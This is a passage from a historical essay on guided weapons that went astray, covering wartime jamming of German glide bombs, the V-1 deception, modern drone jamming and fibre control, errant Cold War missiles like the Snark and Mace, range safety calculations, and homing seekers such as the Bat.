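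Davis and Jones carried two of the 1,000-watt sets at Anzio from January 1944. Over 48 days they went through more than 75 air attacks and jammed more than 100 control signals. The bombs still sank a cruiser and several other ships, and on 15 February one exploded near Jones and damaged her. *The Luftwaffe Anti-Shipping Missile Threat During WW II* (Bogart, 1980) adds that the set on a third ship, the destroyer Woolsey, did not work against the bombs. An Hs 293 that responded to guidance was about as likely to hit off Anzio as it had been off Salerno the previous September, when the Allies had no working jammers. Having the right frequency was evidently not enough when an operator had to search for the channel by hand.

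### Attacking the receiver

The British found a way to avoid the search. The Strassburg receiver, like most radios of the time, mixed the incoming signal with one it generated itself. This produced a signal at the difference between the two frequencies, which the receiver amplified. For a control signal at 49 MHz, it might generate 46 MHz and amplify the 3 MHz difference. The generated frequency changed with the channel so that this difference, called the intermediate frequency, stayed the same.

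The British Type 650 jammer transmitted on two frequencies 3 MHz apart, such as 47.25 and 50.25 MHz. Both signals passed through the receiver's broad input filter and then mixed, producing a strong 3 MHz signal inside the receiver whatever channel the bombardier had chosen.

Lutz advised against the method in March 1944 because the Americans did not know the intermediate frequency accurately enough. An appendix to his handbook gives the best estimate as 2.93 MHz, with an amplified band extending 25 kHz on either side. If those figures were right, two jammers exactly 3 MHz apart would produce a signal 70 kHz off centre, well outside the band, and would have to rely on signal strength alone. The British went ahead anyway, and the Type 650 seems to have worked well. Naval Gazing concludes that the intelligence behind it was correct.

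American engineers concentrated on sending false steering commands. In April 1944 the Airborne Instruments Laboratory on Long Island built a prototype of the MAS, a 250-watt jammer, in just over two weeks. It transmitted one of the Germans' steering tones and could make an Hs 293 keep turning until it crashed into the sea.

German crews had little chance of finding out whether the link to their bombs was being jammed, because in September 1943 Spitfires over Corsica had shot down the only aircraft equipped to listen for jamming.

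### What stopped the bombs

Martin Bollinger, a historian of the glide bombs, traced them from takeoff to impact. The Week's *The Nazi smart bomb that inspired China's most dangerous weapon* gives his totals.

| Stage | Weapons | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Left the airfield | About 1,200 | |
| Launched | About 700 | 58% |
| Responded to guidance | About 470 | 67% |
| Hit, or exploded near enough to do damage | At most 51 | 11% |

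At best, then, one weapon in 24 dispatched did any damage, or one in 14 launched, or one in 9 that responded to guidance. In German operational trials about half had hit. (The Week says that almost a third of the weapons were never launched, but its own totals make it about 42 percent.)

The table shows that most of the shortfall came from bombs that responded to the bombardier's controls but missed. If those 470 bombs had hit as often as in the trials, there would have been 235 hits instead of 51. If the 230 or so bombs that malfunctioned had worked, and had hit at the rate the 470 actually did, they would have added about 25 hits. If the crews had launched the 500 bombs that they brought back, jettisoned or lost, those would have added about 36.

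Jamming may account for part of that, but darkness, smoke, gunfire and moving targets also contributed. Bollinger told the military affairs outlet War is Boring, in an article carried by The Week, that it was "virtually impossible" to hit a ship making more than 20 knots and able to shoot back. He also suspects that radio commands bounced off the sea and interfered with themselves, a failure that would not have been obvious.

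Bollinger considers Allied fighters by far the most important factor, and Price reached the same conclusion about the Mediterranean in 1943. Of 903 sorties, 112 ended with the loss of the bomber before it had launched anything, and another 21 bombers were lost on the way home. Fighters also forced the attacks into dusk and night, when aiming was worse. At a loss rate of 15 percent, only one crew in five would survive ten missions, so experienced bombardiers became rare. The retired admiral who reviewed Bollinger's book for The Washington Times (2010) also cites air raids on the bombers' bases.

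The evidence for jamming is harder to interpret. Sailors on deck were sure that they had seen bombs go out of control when the jamming began. C.I.C. states that after the Navy began assigning jammer ships to all important Mediterranean convoys in the spring of 1944, radio-controlled bombs hit no ship in a convoy that had one. But Lutz warned that so many bombs were defective that it was easy to see one fall and credit the jammer. By Bollinger's figures, a third of those launched failed to respond, so even the crew of a useless jammer would have seen many bombs go out of control.

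The last attacks also do not show whether jamming worked. In August 1944 the Germans launched about 20 bombs off southern France and hit one landing ship. At the campaign's average rate, 20 bombs would have scored one or two hits anyway. The best sign that jamming eventually worked is that the hit rate fell after April 1944 even among bombs that had responded to guidance, though fighter cover was also improving then. Jamming probably mattered less than fighters or the difficulty of aiming, and it may not have mattered much before the spring of 1944.

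### False reports of where the V-1s fell

The V-1 had no radio control to jam. Its crews set the distance before launch and could correct it only if they learned where earlier missiles had landed. Germany relied largely on its agents in Britain for this information, but by 1944 the British security service, MI5, was running those agents.

The Germans were aiming at Tower Bridge in central London, but the missiles tended to fall several miles short, in the suburbs south of the Thames. R. V. Jones, the head of scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, realised that accurate reports would lead the Germans to lengthen the range and move the average point of impact into the centre. He could not invent impact locations, because German reconnaissance aircraft might photograph them and find no damage, or invent impact times, because the Germans knew when they had launched each missile.

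His solution was to have the agents report real craters in north-west London, made by missiles that had flown too far, but give the times at which other missiles had fallen short. A German officer who compared the times with his launch records would conclude that the missiles that fell short had overshot, and would reduce the range.

The Germans could check their agents' reports because some V-1s carried a small radio transmitter, and stations on the Continent took bearings on it until the missile came down. These plots showed missiles falling short. According to Jones, the Germans noticed the conflict but trusted the agents and decided that the radio plots must be wrong.

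The plan caused a dispute among ministers because it would keep the missiles falling on south London. Herbert Morrison, the Home Secretary, objected that the government had no right to decide that people in one district should die so that people in another could live. Supporters answered that fewer people would die if the missiles landed outside the crowded centre. Without the plan, the agents would have had to send true reports, which would help the Germans aim, or send none, which would bring them under suspicion. Jones's parents lived in the area his plan left exposed. Accounts differ on what the ministers authorized, but the false reports continued.

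The number of lives the deception saved is difficult to estimate. It most probably kept the Germans from correcting the range, but impact records cannot show a correction that was never made. V-1s also scattered so widely that their average point of impact could shift by a mile or two by chance, and the Germans might have left the range alone in any case.

An attacker today can check its aim with satellite images or video from a second drone, so false reports from agents alone would do little to mislead it. But information from the ground is still useful, and Ukraine restricts publication of pictures from missile strikes partly to stop Russia from using them to adjust its aim.

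### False positions from satellite signals

Many bombs and drones now steer towards coordinates by satellite navigation. They need no operator in flight, but the signals come from some 20,000 kilometres away and are extremely weak, so a jammer near the target can overpower them. The weapon then has to rely on inertial guidance, which drifts. If a cheap accelerometer reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, a glide bomb will be 72 metres off after two minutes.

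Russian glide bombs, ordinary bombs fitted with wings and a guidance kit, have this weakness. JAPCC's *Countering Russia's Glide Bomb Warfare in Ukraine* (2025), a study from a NATO-accredited air power centre, gives their circular error probable as 8 to 15 metres in good conditions and "poor" under jamming. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet citing Forbes, reports that Russia came to need up to 16 bombs to be sure of hitting one target. If "sure" means a 95 percent chance, each bomb had about a 17 percent chance of hitting. This is a third-hand wartime claim from one side. Leaked US documents also showed concern about Russian jamming of the American satellite-guided bombs supplied to Ukraine, according to RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*.

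The Russian remedy resembles the antenna on the Hs 293. In early 2024 Russian engineers fitted the bombs with receivers that use several antenna elements to block signals from particular directions. An array of eight elements can block about seven jammers. Trench Art's *To Deflect Russia's 'Miracle' Glide-Bombs, a Ukrainian Team Invented a New Jammer* quotes the leader of a Ukrainian team that responded to the eight-channel version with eight-fold jamming coverage.

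Spoofing goes further by giving the receiver a false position. A drone steers until its receiver shows the coordinates of the target. If the receiver places it 10 kilometres too far south, the drone comes down 10 kilometres north of the target, even though every part aboard works correctly. Jones's agents had the same effect on the V-1 crews, who would correct an error that did not exist.

Such drones can also cross borders. In August 2025 one crashed in a field in southern Estonia, which was not at war. Estonian security officials judged that it was probably a Ukrainian drone that Russian jamming had pushed off course on its way to a target in Russia. The drone exploded, but nobody was hurt. This was an accident by the definitions used here.

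Jamming is a more doubtful explanation for the roughly 20 Russian drones that entered Polish airspace on the night of 9 to 10 September 2025. Polish and allied fighters shot some of them down. Belarus, which some of the drones had crossed, said that jamming had sent them off course, but the Polish government called the incursion deliberate. The number of drones suggests it was not an accident, because jamming usually scatters drones rather than sending so many into one country in a single night. But jamming leaves no mark on a wreck, so it remains a plausible cause and is also easy to claim falsely. A house in the village of Wyryki lost its roof that night, and Polish newspapers reported that a missile from a Polish fighter had hit it, much as the interceptors' rockets caused damage at Palmdale in 1956.

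### Wires and fibre

The surest way to protect a command link from jamming is to stop using radio. Germany designed the Hs 293B, a version of the Hs 293 that received its commands through a pair of thin wires. The wires unwound from reels on both the bomb and the aircraft, reaching up to 12 kilometres. The radio parts at each end were fairly easy to replace with wired ones, but the Hs 293B was never used in combat.

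Guiding the weapon by wire would have removed only one of the lesser causes of failure, by Bollinger's ranking. The bomber would still have had to fly straight and level within reach of Allied fighters, and the bombardier would still have had to see the weapon's flare through smoke and darkness.

The same idea has been far more useful in Ukraine. United24 Media reports that Ukrainian jamming pushed Russia towards costlier drones steered through optical fibre, and Ukraine now flies them as well. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre that carries commands out and video back, so there is no radio signal to jam or locate. The picture stays clear even when the drone drops behind a hill or a building. Unlike the German bombardier, the operator can sit under cover many kilometres away.

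The fibre also has drawbacks. The spool takes up weight that could otherwise go to explosive or batteries, and the length of the fibre strictly limits the drone's range. The fibre can snag on trees or break in a sharp turn, and the drone is then lost, just as if its radio had been jammed. Fibre left on the ground can also lead a search party back towards the operator.

### Letting the drone finish the flight

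Another answer to jamming is to let the drone steer itself at the end of its flight. The operator marks a target in the video picture, and an onboard computer tracks that patch of the image and steers the drone towards it. The drone then needs no link over the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often worst because the drone is close to the enemy's jammers and so low that the ground may block its operator's signal. Onboard tracking would also have made Jones's kind of deception useless, since the drone corrects its aim using the image of the target rather than anyone's reports.

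The rest of the flight remains exposed to jamming. If the drone relies on satellite navigation or radio command to reach the area, a jammer placed farther forward can stop it before the operator has marked a target. A drone that compares the ground below with a stored map does not need satellite signals, but it has trouble over water, over snow and at night. Smoke works against a camera as well as it did against Balke's bombardier. A tracker can also switch from its target to a similar object nearby, an error homing weapons have made since the 1940s.

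Cutting the link also prevents the operator from calling off an attack. A bombardier over Anzio who realized he had targeted a hospital ship could still steer his bomb into the sea. An operator whose drone has locked on in a jammed area cannot divert it, and cannot see what it is approaching or whether someone has just walked into view.

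## Missiles that flew off course and the limits of range safety

Cold War missiles also strayed without enemy interference. When a gyroscope failed or a rocket stage fired too early, the missile flew on, in several cases across a border. Test ranges fitted missiles with equipment to end such flights, but it also failed on two of the longest ones.

### How a small error grows

If a missile holds a heading that is wrong by a constant angle θ, its sideways miss after a distance d is about

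miss = d × tan θ

A missile that flies one degree off course for 2,000 miles would end up about 35 miles off its intended path if the earth were flat (2,000 × 0.0175). The earth's curve reduces this to 33 miles, because two straight routes over a globe spread apart more and more slowly and begin to converge a quarter of the way round. A one-degree error over 6,350 miles, the range the US Air Force wanted from its Snark missile, comes to 69 miles, compared with 111 by the flat formula.

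When a missile's gyroscope drifts steadily, the miss grows with the square of the flight time, because the heading error itself keeps growing. If the gyroscope drifts at a rate ω, in radians per hour, and the missile flies at speed v, the miss after time t is roughly ½vωt². At 550 mph, a drift of a tenth of a degree per hour puts a missile less than 8 miles off course after four hours, but 64 miles off after eleven and a half, the time it would take to fly 6,350 miles. A V-2 was in the air for only about five minutes, so slow drift had little effect on its accuracy.

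### The Snark

The Snark was a pilotless jet the size of a fighter, designed to carry a nuclear warhead from the United States to the Soviet Union. Its maker, Northrop, tried to correct gyroscope drift by sighting on stars. In such a system, a computer works out where a chosen star should appear and points a small telescope there. If the star is off centre, the gyroscopes have drifted, and the computer corrects them. This keeps the error from growing as long as the telescope works.

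An error of one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) in the angle between a star and the vertical shifts the calculated position by one nautical mile. In June 1950 the Air Force asked for a circular error probable of 1,500 feet, which corresponds to about 15 arcseconds, or the width of a small coin seen from 300 metres.

Northrop first tracked stars in daylight from the ground in January 1948. Between 1953 and 1958, it tested the guidance system on 196 flights aboard B-45 bombers. The equipment weighed almost a ton. Werrell writes that the system worked, but not for very long, a serious fault in a missile that had to fly for half a day. Northrop claimed a circular error probable of 1.4 nautical miles.

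The Snark missile itself was much less accurate. On flights out to 2,100 miles, its circular error probable was 20 miles, equivalent to a constant heading error of just over half a degree. Between June 1958 and May 1959, the Air Force flew seven Snarks over the full range, towards Ascension Island in the South Atlantic. Only one reached the target area, and it landed 4.2 nautical miles to the left. No Snark completed a guidance trial successfully until February 1960. The first full-range test also revealed that existing maps showed Ascension in the wrong place. No instrument aboard could have detected this, but Werrell notes that it hardly mattered compared with the missile's own errors.

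CSIS's *SM-62 Snark* gives smaller miss distances of 31.5 kilometres with inertial guidance alone and about 8 kilometres after Northrop added star tracking. The first figure is close to Werrell's 20 miles. The second almost exactly matches the miss distance of the best full-range flight, so it may describe that flight rather than the missile's typical accuracy.

By mid-1954 the Air Force had relaxed its accuracy requirement from 1,500 to 8,000 feet. The coming hydrogen bombs would destroy a larger area, but most military targets would survive even one that fell 20 miles away.

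The Snark was unreliable as well as inaccurate. Only one of the last ten launched flew the planned distance. Test results suggested that a Snark had a one in three chance of getting off the ground, and people at Cape Canaveral in Florida joked about the "Snark-infested waters" offshore. The only operational unit, in Maine, reached full readiness in February 1961. The next month President Kennedy asked Congress to phase out the missile, and the Air Force disbanded the unit in June.

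### Juárez and the safety line

In 1946 the Army began flying captured V-2s at White Sands in New Mexico, on a range 90 miles long and 35 miles wide. The range was close to the city of El Paso, so an inaccurate missile there could endanger more people than one over the open Atlantic.

The V-2s carried a radio cut-off that could stop the fuel. The rocket would keep coasting, but it would land sooner than if the engine had burned all its fuel. Ignoring air resistance, a projectile launched at the best angle with speed v travels a distance of v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A V-2 at the end of its burn was moving at about 4,700 feet per second, enough to carry it some 130 miles. At half that speed it would travel only 32 miles. The cut-off could therefore shorten a flight substantially if used early, but it had no effect once the fuel had run out.

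The White Sands Missile Range Museum's *The V-2 Program* (2020) records several occasions when range safety worked. On the first flight, in April 1946, a carbon vane that steered the exhaust broke, and the operators ended the flight after 19 seconds. In November, another V-2 swung about violently and then levelled off at 300 feet. The operators waited until it had passed the living quarters before shutting it down.

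On 29 May 1947, a Hermes II rocket that was supposed to fly north flew south over El Paso and crashed outside Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, leaving a crater 24 feet deep. The rocket was a V-2 with a winged test payload on its nose, and White Eagle Aerospace's *The Hermes II Incident* reports that it had enlarged tail surfaces to keep it stable. Nobody was hurt, although the rocket narrowly missed a store of powder and dynamite belonging to mining companies. Time's *Safety Man* reports that people in Juárez were celebrating a fiesta and thought the explosion was part of it.

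Everyone at White Sands blamed a faulty gyroscope. Accounts of the engine cut-off differ. The museum writes that the rocket changed course near the end of its burn, so the cut-off signal had little or no effect. Harold Turner, the range commander, told the El Paso Times that the safety staff had misjudged the situation by not shutting off the engine as soon as the rocket swerved. Alamogordo Town News' *Alamogordo, White Sands and The Missiles that Blew Up in Alamogordo & Juarez* reprints that report. This Day in Aviation adds that a scientist physically restrained the safety officer. Turner's version deserves the most weight, since he gave it straight after the crash and it reflected badly on his own command. The story about the scientist would fit his account but needs better evidence.

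American officers hurried across the border to express regret, and the United States later apologized and paid for the damage. Another V-2 had landed near the town of Alamogordo two weeks earlier. The Army stopped firing until July while it devised a proper safety system.

Herbert Karsch, who built the safety system, posted two observers with telescopes, one to follow the rocket's movement north and south and the other its movement east and west. A screen with curved lines stood in front of each telescope. If the rocket crossed a line, it was likely to leave the range, and Karsch could cut off its fuel. A second signal would blow off its nose, which spoiled its streamlining and brought it down sooner. He later got an analogue computer that used the observers' measurements to continuously predict where the rocket would land.

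Range safety officers have worked in broadly this way ever since. Radar or another sensor tracks the missile, and a computer calculates where it would fall if its engine stopped then. A map shows lines that this impact point must not cross. If the point approaches a line, the officer sends a coded radio command. A receiver in the missile decodes the command, and an explosive charge breaks up the missile or ends its thrust.

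The officer has very little time to decide. Under the simple formula above, the predicted range grows at 2va/g, where a is the missile's acceleration. When the missile is traveling at 4,700 feet per second and accelerating at five times gravity, its predicted impact point moves about nine miles every second. If the officer takes two seconds to check whether the fault is in the missile or in the tracking, the impact point moves 18 miles, but if he acts at once on a bad measurement, he destroys a healthy missile.

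A destruct charge also adds its own danger. In June 1951, explosives meant to break up a V-2 in flight went off when the rocket had risen about six inches, because pins in the firing circuit touched live contacts as it lifted. Designers have to make such a charge hard to set off by accident but certain to go off on command, and each aim makes the other harder to achieve.

### Destruct signals without effect

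On 5 December 1956 the Air Force launched a Snark from Cape Canaveral to fly towards Puerto Rico, turn round and come back. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day They Lost the Snark* (2004) reports that radars soon showed it veering right of its course by eight miles for every hundred it flew, a heading error of about 4.6 degrees. The deviation grew in proportion to distance, which suggests a constant heading error rather than a gyroscope that kept drifting.

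The Snark then did not respond to commands to correct its course. At Mayaguana in the Bahamas, about 600 miles from the Cape, it would have been nearly 50 miles off course. The safety officer there sent the destruct signal, as did stations farther along the range, but the signal had no effect. Fighters took off from Puerto Rico too late to catch the missile. At St Lucia, the last station with a chance to destroy it, staff later described four men marching round the safety console in a "conga line", each stopping to try the destruct signal. The Snark was last seen off Venezuela, flying towards the Brazilian jungle.

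The Air Force concluded that the voltage on the missile's main power line had dropped too low to switch the destruct system to its emergency battery. A switch held open by the main supply would have avoided this failure by closing automatically when the voltage fell. Northrop gave later Snarks a second power line. Low voltage may also explain why the missile did not respond to steering commands.

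Werrell writes that a Brazilian farmer found the missile in 1982, while CSIS gives 1983. Another report says hunters found it in the state of Maranhão, 2,800 miles from the Cape. J. P. Anderson, a former range contractor who wrote the magazine's account, doubts that it flew that far because, with the usual fuel for a 1,900-mile round trip plus one spare hour, the Snark could have flown only about 2,450 miles, reaching no farther than Amapá, on the border with French Guiana. He looked for a definitive account of the discovery but found none.

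Ten years later a destruct system failed for a different reason. The Mace was a nuclear missile that navigated by comparing a radar picture of the ground with images on a strip of film. In 1966 a unit at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida began converting 20 retired Maces into targets for fighter pilots. The sea had no features for the radar to match, so the technicians used only the holes punched in the film, which triggered the autopilot's turns.

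On 4 January 1967 a Mace drone flew out over the Gulf of Mexico and missed its first left turn. Segler, a guidance technician in the unit, describes what followed in *Santa Rosa Island*. The safety officer repeatedly pressed the destruct switch, but the drone continued south. Two fighters fired missiles at it and missed. A third fighter missed twice, then hit it with cannon fire without bringing it down, and turned back about 300 miles short of Cuba. The drone crossed western Cuba, ran out of fuel and fell into the Caribbean about 100 miles beyond the island.

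The flight came just over four years after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States had no embassy in Havana, so the State Department asked the Swiss embassy to tell Fidel Castro's government that the flight was an accident. The Pentagon announced the flight at 11:21 a.m., when it expected the drone to run out of fuel.

Investigators never established why the drone missed its turn. The fault could have been in the film motor, the relay and switches that read the holes, or the hydraulics. To test the destruct system, they fired the same kind of explosive cord on a spare pair of wings, and it left a dent about half an inch deep in each. A stronger charge later cut both wings off. So the drone over the Gulf may well have received the destruct signal and fired its charge, although the test could not rule out a dead receiver.

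Segler wrote his account long afterwards, but TAC Missileers' *Errant Mace Over Cuba*, a veterans' collection, shows that four newspapers carried the story the next day. Segler also writes that the booster did not light at the unit's first launch attempt because a hand-cranked generator delivered too little current. The Air Force had fitted these generators to its Maces in Germany and tested them only in simulated launches. By Segler's account, none of the modified missiles could have launched.

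### The Athena in the Mexican desert

Some missiles that fly off course leave nothing for range safety crews to destroy. The Athena was a 50-foot rocket that the Air Force fired from Green River, Utah, to White Sands to study how warheads re-enter the atmosphere. Its first two stages carried it to about 200 miles. It then turned over while coasting, and the last two stages drove a model warhead back down at 15,250 mph.

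On 11 July 1970 the fourth stage of one Athena ignited before the missile had turned downwards, and it pushed the payload about 400 nautical miles too far. Eckles (2021), in *In 1970, An Athena Missile Went Deep Into Mexico*, writes that staff at White Sands watched helplessly as it passed. A former radar controller, commenting on the article, recalled that several radars were still following a radio transponder on the guidance section, which had already separated from the payload. Another radar had switched to the payload's own echo and showed it climbing away to the south. By the time anyone understood this, the solid-fuel stage had presumably burned out, so there was no thrust left to stop.

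The payload contained two small pellets of radioactive cobalt-57. *USAF Accidentally Launched Rocket into Mexico's Mapimi Desert 45 Years Ago* (Barclay, 2015) wrongly describes this as the material of a "salted bomb", a weapon designed to spread lasting fallout. That material is cobalt-60. Cobalt-57 gives off weaker radiation, and its radioactivity halves in about nine months.

Sources also disagree on how far the missile went. A memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon put the impact 180 to 200 miles south of the border, while Eckles puts it 450 miles into Mexico. The larger figure probably measures the distance from White Sands, since it nearly matches the overshoot.

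Mexico agreed to a search and reminded the Americans of a Pershing missile that had landed just inside its territory in September 1967. The search team expected to need four days, but it searched from the air and questioned ranchers for more than two weeks before an aircraft with radiation detectors found the spot on 2 August. There was a small crater, a few pieces of metal and some contaminated sand, with a radiation level of about 0.6 millirem per hour. The searchers thought they would only need to fill in the hole.

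The Mexican government asked that radiation at the site be reduced to 0.5 millirem or less. After weeks of negotiation, the Americans sent a train with sleeping cars, a dining car and earth-moving equipment. They removed all military markings and timed the train to clear customs in Juárez just after midnight. The crew built a road into the desert and filled 60 drums with soil, which would have been about 20 tons if the drums were the usual size. A newspaper reported that 200,000 tons had been removed. The crew finished early, but Mexico held them to the agreed departure date, so they graded the streets of the nearest village and worked on its water system. The operation cost $104,000.

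### The missile in Lake Inari

On 28 December 1984 the Soviet navy fired a target missile for gunnery practice over the Barents Sea. It went the wrong way, crossed a corner of Norway and came down in Lake Inari in northern Finland. Norwegian radar tracked it, according to Time's *Wayward Missile*, and a bear hunter near the border heard a bang and saw a flame cross the sky. The Norwegian government announced the flight on 2 January, and Finland confirmed it only after that.

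Some early reports called the weapon a cruise missile, which would have made the incident far more serious. US Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger said the Soviets had shot it down themselves, but Los Angeles Times' *Aides Scramble for Missile Explanation* describes Pentagon officials correcting him. A mailman and reindeer herder found a piece of plastic on the ice at the end of January, and divers located the rest. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985) reports that the Finns judged the missile to be an old, unarmed type from 1971 or 1972.

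The Soviet Union apologized to both countries. Finland returned the wreckage, and the Soviet Union paid for the search (Torikka, 2019). The Soviets seem never to have published a technical cause, and once they had the wreckage back, only they could examine it further.

### Calculating the danger

Range safety staff need a way to decide whether a launch is safe enough before it happens. The usual measure is the expected number of casualties, which for any one area is

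E = P(failure) × P(impact in the area) × population density × lethal area

P(impact in the area) is the chance that a failed missile comes down in that area. The lethal area is the ground over which the impact would kill or injure people. Adding the results for every area within reach gives the launch's total risk.

Suppose that one missile in 20 fails in a way that could take it off the range, and that one in 100 of those would land on a particular town. The town has 50,000 people in 10 square miles, or 5,000 per square mile. If the impact harms everyone within 100 feet, the lethal area is about 0.0011 square miles. Then

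E = 0.05 × 0.01 × 5,000 × 0.0011 = 0.00275

or one casualty for every 360 or so launches. US rules for commercial space launches now limit the expected number to 0.0001 for the public as a whole, so this missile would exceed the limit 27 times over. A flight termination system that stops 90 percent of failed missiles would cut the figure to 0.000275, which is still too high. One that stops 99 percent would bring it down to 0.0000275, well within the limit.

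That last step is valid only if the termination system fails independently of the missile. The two failures were probably not independent on the 1956 Snark, since the same low voltage that disabled the destruct system may also have caused the operators to lose control of the steering. Range safety depends on the chance that the termination system works in a missile that is already malfunctioning, which a test on a working missile does not measure.

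Population figures can also mislead. In December 1997 an American AGM-129 cruise missile crashed at the end of a test near Dugway, in the Utah desert. According to the U.S. Air Force, it hit the site of a cosmic ray observatory run by a group of universities and damaged two trailers. The average population density for that desert would be close to zero, even though it contained the observatory. The lethal area is just as uncertain. If the Juárez rocket had struck the dynamite store, the lethal area would have been many times larger than the crater.

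The calculation leaves out politics. In 1963 the US Air Force considered test-firing Minuteman missiles from their operational base in Montana. One general argued that reliability was no longer a limiting factor, but a memorandum quoted by Barclay warned that a missile whose engine failed to shut down could fly over Canada and Western Europe and land in Africa. The expected casualties from one such flight might have been small, but the Air Force moved the tests to the California coast.

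### Zagreb and automatic destruction

On the night of 10 March 2022, two weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a Tu-141 crashed near a student dormitory in Zagreb, Croatia. The Tu-141 is a six-ton Soviet jet drone from the 1970s, built to photograph a route set before launch and then land by parachute. This one had come from the direction of Ukraine and spent most of an hour over Romania, Hungary and Croatia, all NATO members. The crash damaged parked cars but hurt nobody. Croatian investigators found the remains of an aerial bomb in the wreck. Russia and Ukraine each denied launching the drone.

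Nobody has publicly established why the drone flew so far, though its path resembles that of the Mace, which also missed a turn and flew on until its fuel ran out. Unlike the Mace, the drone had no safety officer watching it. Flight termination systems are used on test ranges, but armed forces generally leave them off weapons in service, partly because an enemy who learned the code could use it. Stopping a long-range drone that strays in wartime therefore depends on the air defences of the countries it flies over, and in this case three countries did not shoot it down.

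Flight termination on test ranges and at launch sites has improved a good deal. In an automated system, a computer aboard the vehicle calculates its position from satellite navigation and inertial sensors, compares it with limits that engineers loaded before launch, and fires the destruct charge if the vehicle crosses them. SpaceX began relying on such a system for its Falcon 9 rocket in 2017. The system needs no ground radar or radio command, which removes two weak points of the older arrangement, and it acts without waiting for a person to decide. People still decide when a vehicle should be destroyed, but they do so weeks earlier, when they write the rules. A false satellite signal could in principle give the computer a wrong position, which is one reason for including the inertial sensors.

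A destruct charge also has to be strong enough to destroy the vehicle. On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's much larger Starship lost control over the Gulf of Mexico on its first full test flight. The automated system fired its explosives, but the rocket kept tumbling for about 40 seconds before it broke up. SpaceX fitted stronger charges for the next flight, as the engineers at Eglin had done in 1967.

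## Homing weapons that chose the wrong target

Range safety officers watch for missiles that leave their planned course, but this is little help when a homing missile locks onto the wrong object, because its gyroscopes, engine and fins all work and it often hits what it is following.

### How a seeker picks a target

Almost everything reflects radar or gives off some heat or noise, so designers restrict which signals a seeker accepts and have it follow the strongest of those, or sometimes the first to arrive. The circuit has no representation of a ship or an aircraft, only a voltage that some objects raise more than others.

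A radar seeker's window has a width, set by the beam, and a depth, set by timing. The beam spreads over an angle of roughly λ/D radians, where λ is the wavelength and D is the diameter of the antenna. The US Navy's Bat, a glide bomb of 1945, used a wavelength of 92 millimetres. If its antenna was 40 centimetres across, the beam was about 13 degrees wide and covered nearly half a mile at a distance of two miles. An echo from distance R returns after 2R/c, where c is the speed of light, so a receiver switched on for one microsecond picks up echoes from a slice 150 metres deep. A ship, the pier beside it and several other ships can fit in that space.

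The power of an echo follows

P ∝ σ / R⁴

where σ, the radar cross-section, measures how strongly an object reflects. An oil tank 10 percent farther away than a ship returns the stronger echo if it reflects about one and a half times as well (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46). A ship's cross-section also changes with the viewing angle, so the strongest echo when the crew release the bomb may not be the strongest a minute later.

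### The Bat

The Bat was a wooden glider that carried a 1,000-pound bomb and its own radar. Its forerunner, the Pelican, had only a receiver, so the launching aircraft had to keep its own radar pointed at the target. According to *SWOD Series* (Parsch, 2004), the Navy gave up the Pelican in 1944 because the aircraft that carried it had too little range and there were too few to convert. A Bat crew waited until both the bomb's radar and the aircraft's had picked up the target, then released the bomb and turned away, after which nobody could correct its course.

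An article by Alpers for the Warfare History Network describes six combat drops.

| Date in 1945 | Bats dropped | Aimed at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | 2 | Shipping | Both missed |
| 28 April | 1 | Transport at a dock | Hit a small freighter behind it |
| 28 April | 1 | The same transport | Hit a small freighter in front of it |
| 28 April | 1 | The same transport | Hit an oil tank ashore |
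| 27 May | 1 | Destroyer | Blew off the bow, and the ship sank |

*Family Tree & History of the ASM-N-2 BAT Glide Bomb* (Pedersen, 2009) lists only one drop for 23 April, which was made "blind" after mechanical failures.

The attack of 28 April on the harbour at Balikpapan in Borneo shows the problem best. All three bombs missed the transport they were aimed at and destroyed something else. The weapons officers were convinced that the bombs' radars had picked up the right ship before release. The third bomb flew towards the transport until it was about 2,000 feet away, or four to seven seconds at the Bat's usual speeds, and then turned 45 degrees towards the shore.

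Pedersen writes that this bomb homed on the strongest return it received. He adds that engineers in the 1940s could not build a receiver that coped with the steep rise in signal as the bomb approached. This weakness may explain the late turn. An echo grows about 30,000 times stronger between five miles and 2,000 feet. Once the receiver reaches its limit, a ship dead ahead no longer registers as stronger than a big steel tank to one side.

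The tank belonged to a refinery that the Navy had agreed to spare. Pedersen says its Dutch owners had asked for this, while Alpers says the site had been British. Both may be partly right, since the refinery belonged to Royal Dutch Shell, an Anglo-Dutch company.

Pedersen puts the Bat's accuracy in combat at 50 percent and blames poorly trained crews and a lack of repair facilities. The squadron that made these drops had only ten days of training. But the percentage depends on what counts as a hit. In the table, four of the six bombs struck something, but only one struck its target. More training would have prevented the trouble at Balikpapan only if it had taught crews to avoid harbours, because the seeker could not tell the target from other objects. Parsch (2003), in *Bureau of Standards SWOD MK 9/ASM-N-2 Bat*, reports that near land the bomb tended to home on docks and mountains. The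 crews worked around this by choosing places with only one thing to hit. Alpers reports that the squadron took to hunting ships on the open sea.

The Bat's results after the war fit this pattern. After engineers corrected a tail shape that made the bomb overshoot, 17 of 20 drops succeeded in trials that ended in 1949. But a 1948 test against an old battleship went badly, partly because of radar interference from other ships and aircraft, and the Bat failed four times in a row in war games off Hawaii. The Navy retired it in the early 1950s. NIST, the government laboratory that helped design it, says some 2,600 were "deployed". Alpers gives almost exactly that number as left over when the war ended, so most of them probably never left storage.

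### Torpedoes that came back

On the night of 24 October 1944 the American submarine Tang fired the last of her 24 torpedoes at a crippled transport in the Formosa Strait. Her crew had spent about an hour checking the final two, pulling both partly out of their tubes to inspect the gyroscopes and confirm that the steering moved freely. The 23rd torpedo ran straight. The 24th curved sharply to the left as soon as it cleared the tube, leaping out of the water as it went. Tang went to emergency speed and tried to swing clear, but the torpedo hit her near the stern about 20 seconds after firing. She sank with 78 men, and nine survived. The Navy's damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, relies on the survivors' accounts.

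This was a steering fault and didn't involve a seeker. The Mark 18 torpedo had preset guidance, with a gyroscope to hold it on course, and would have circled even with no ships nearby. The report doesn't identify the part that failed.

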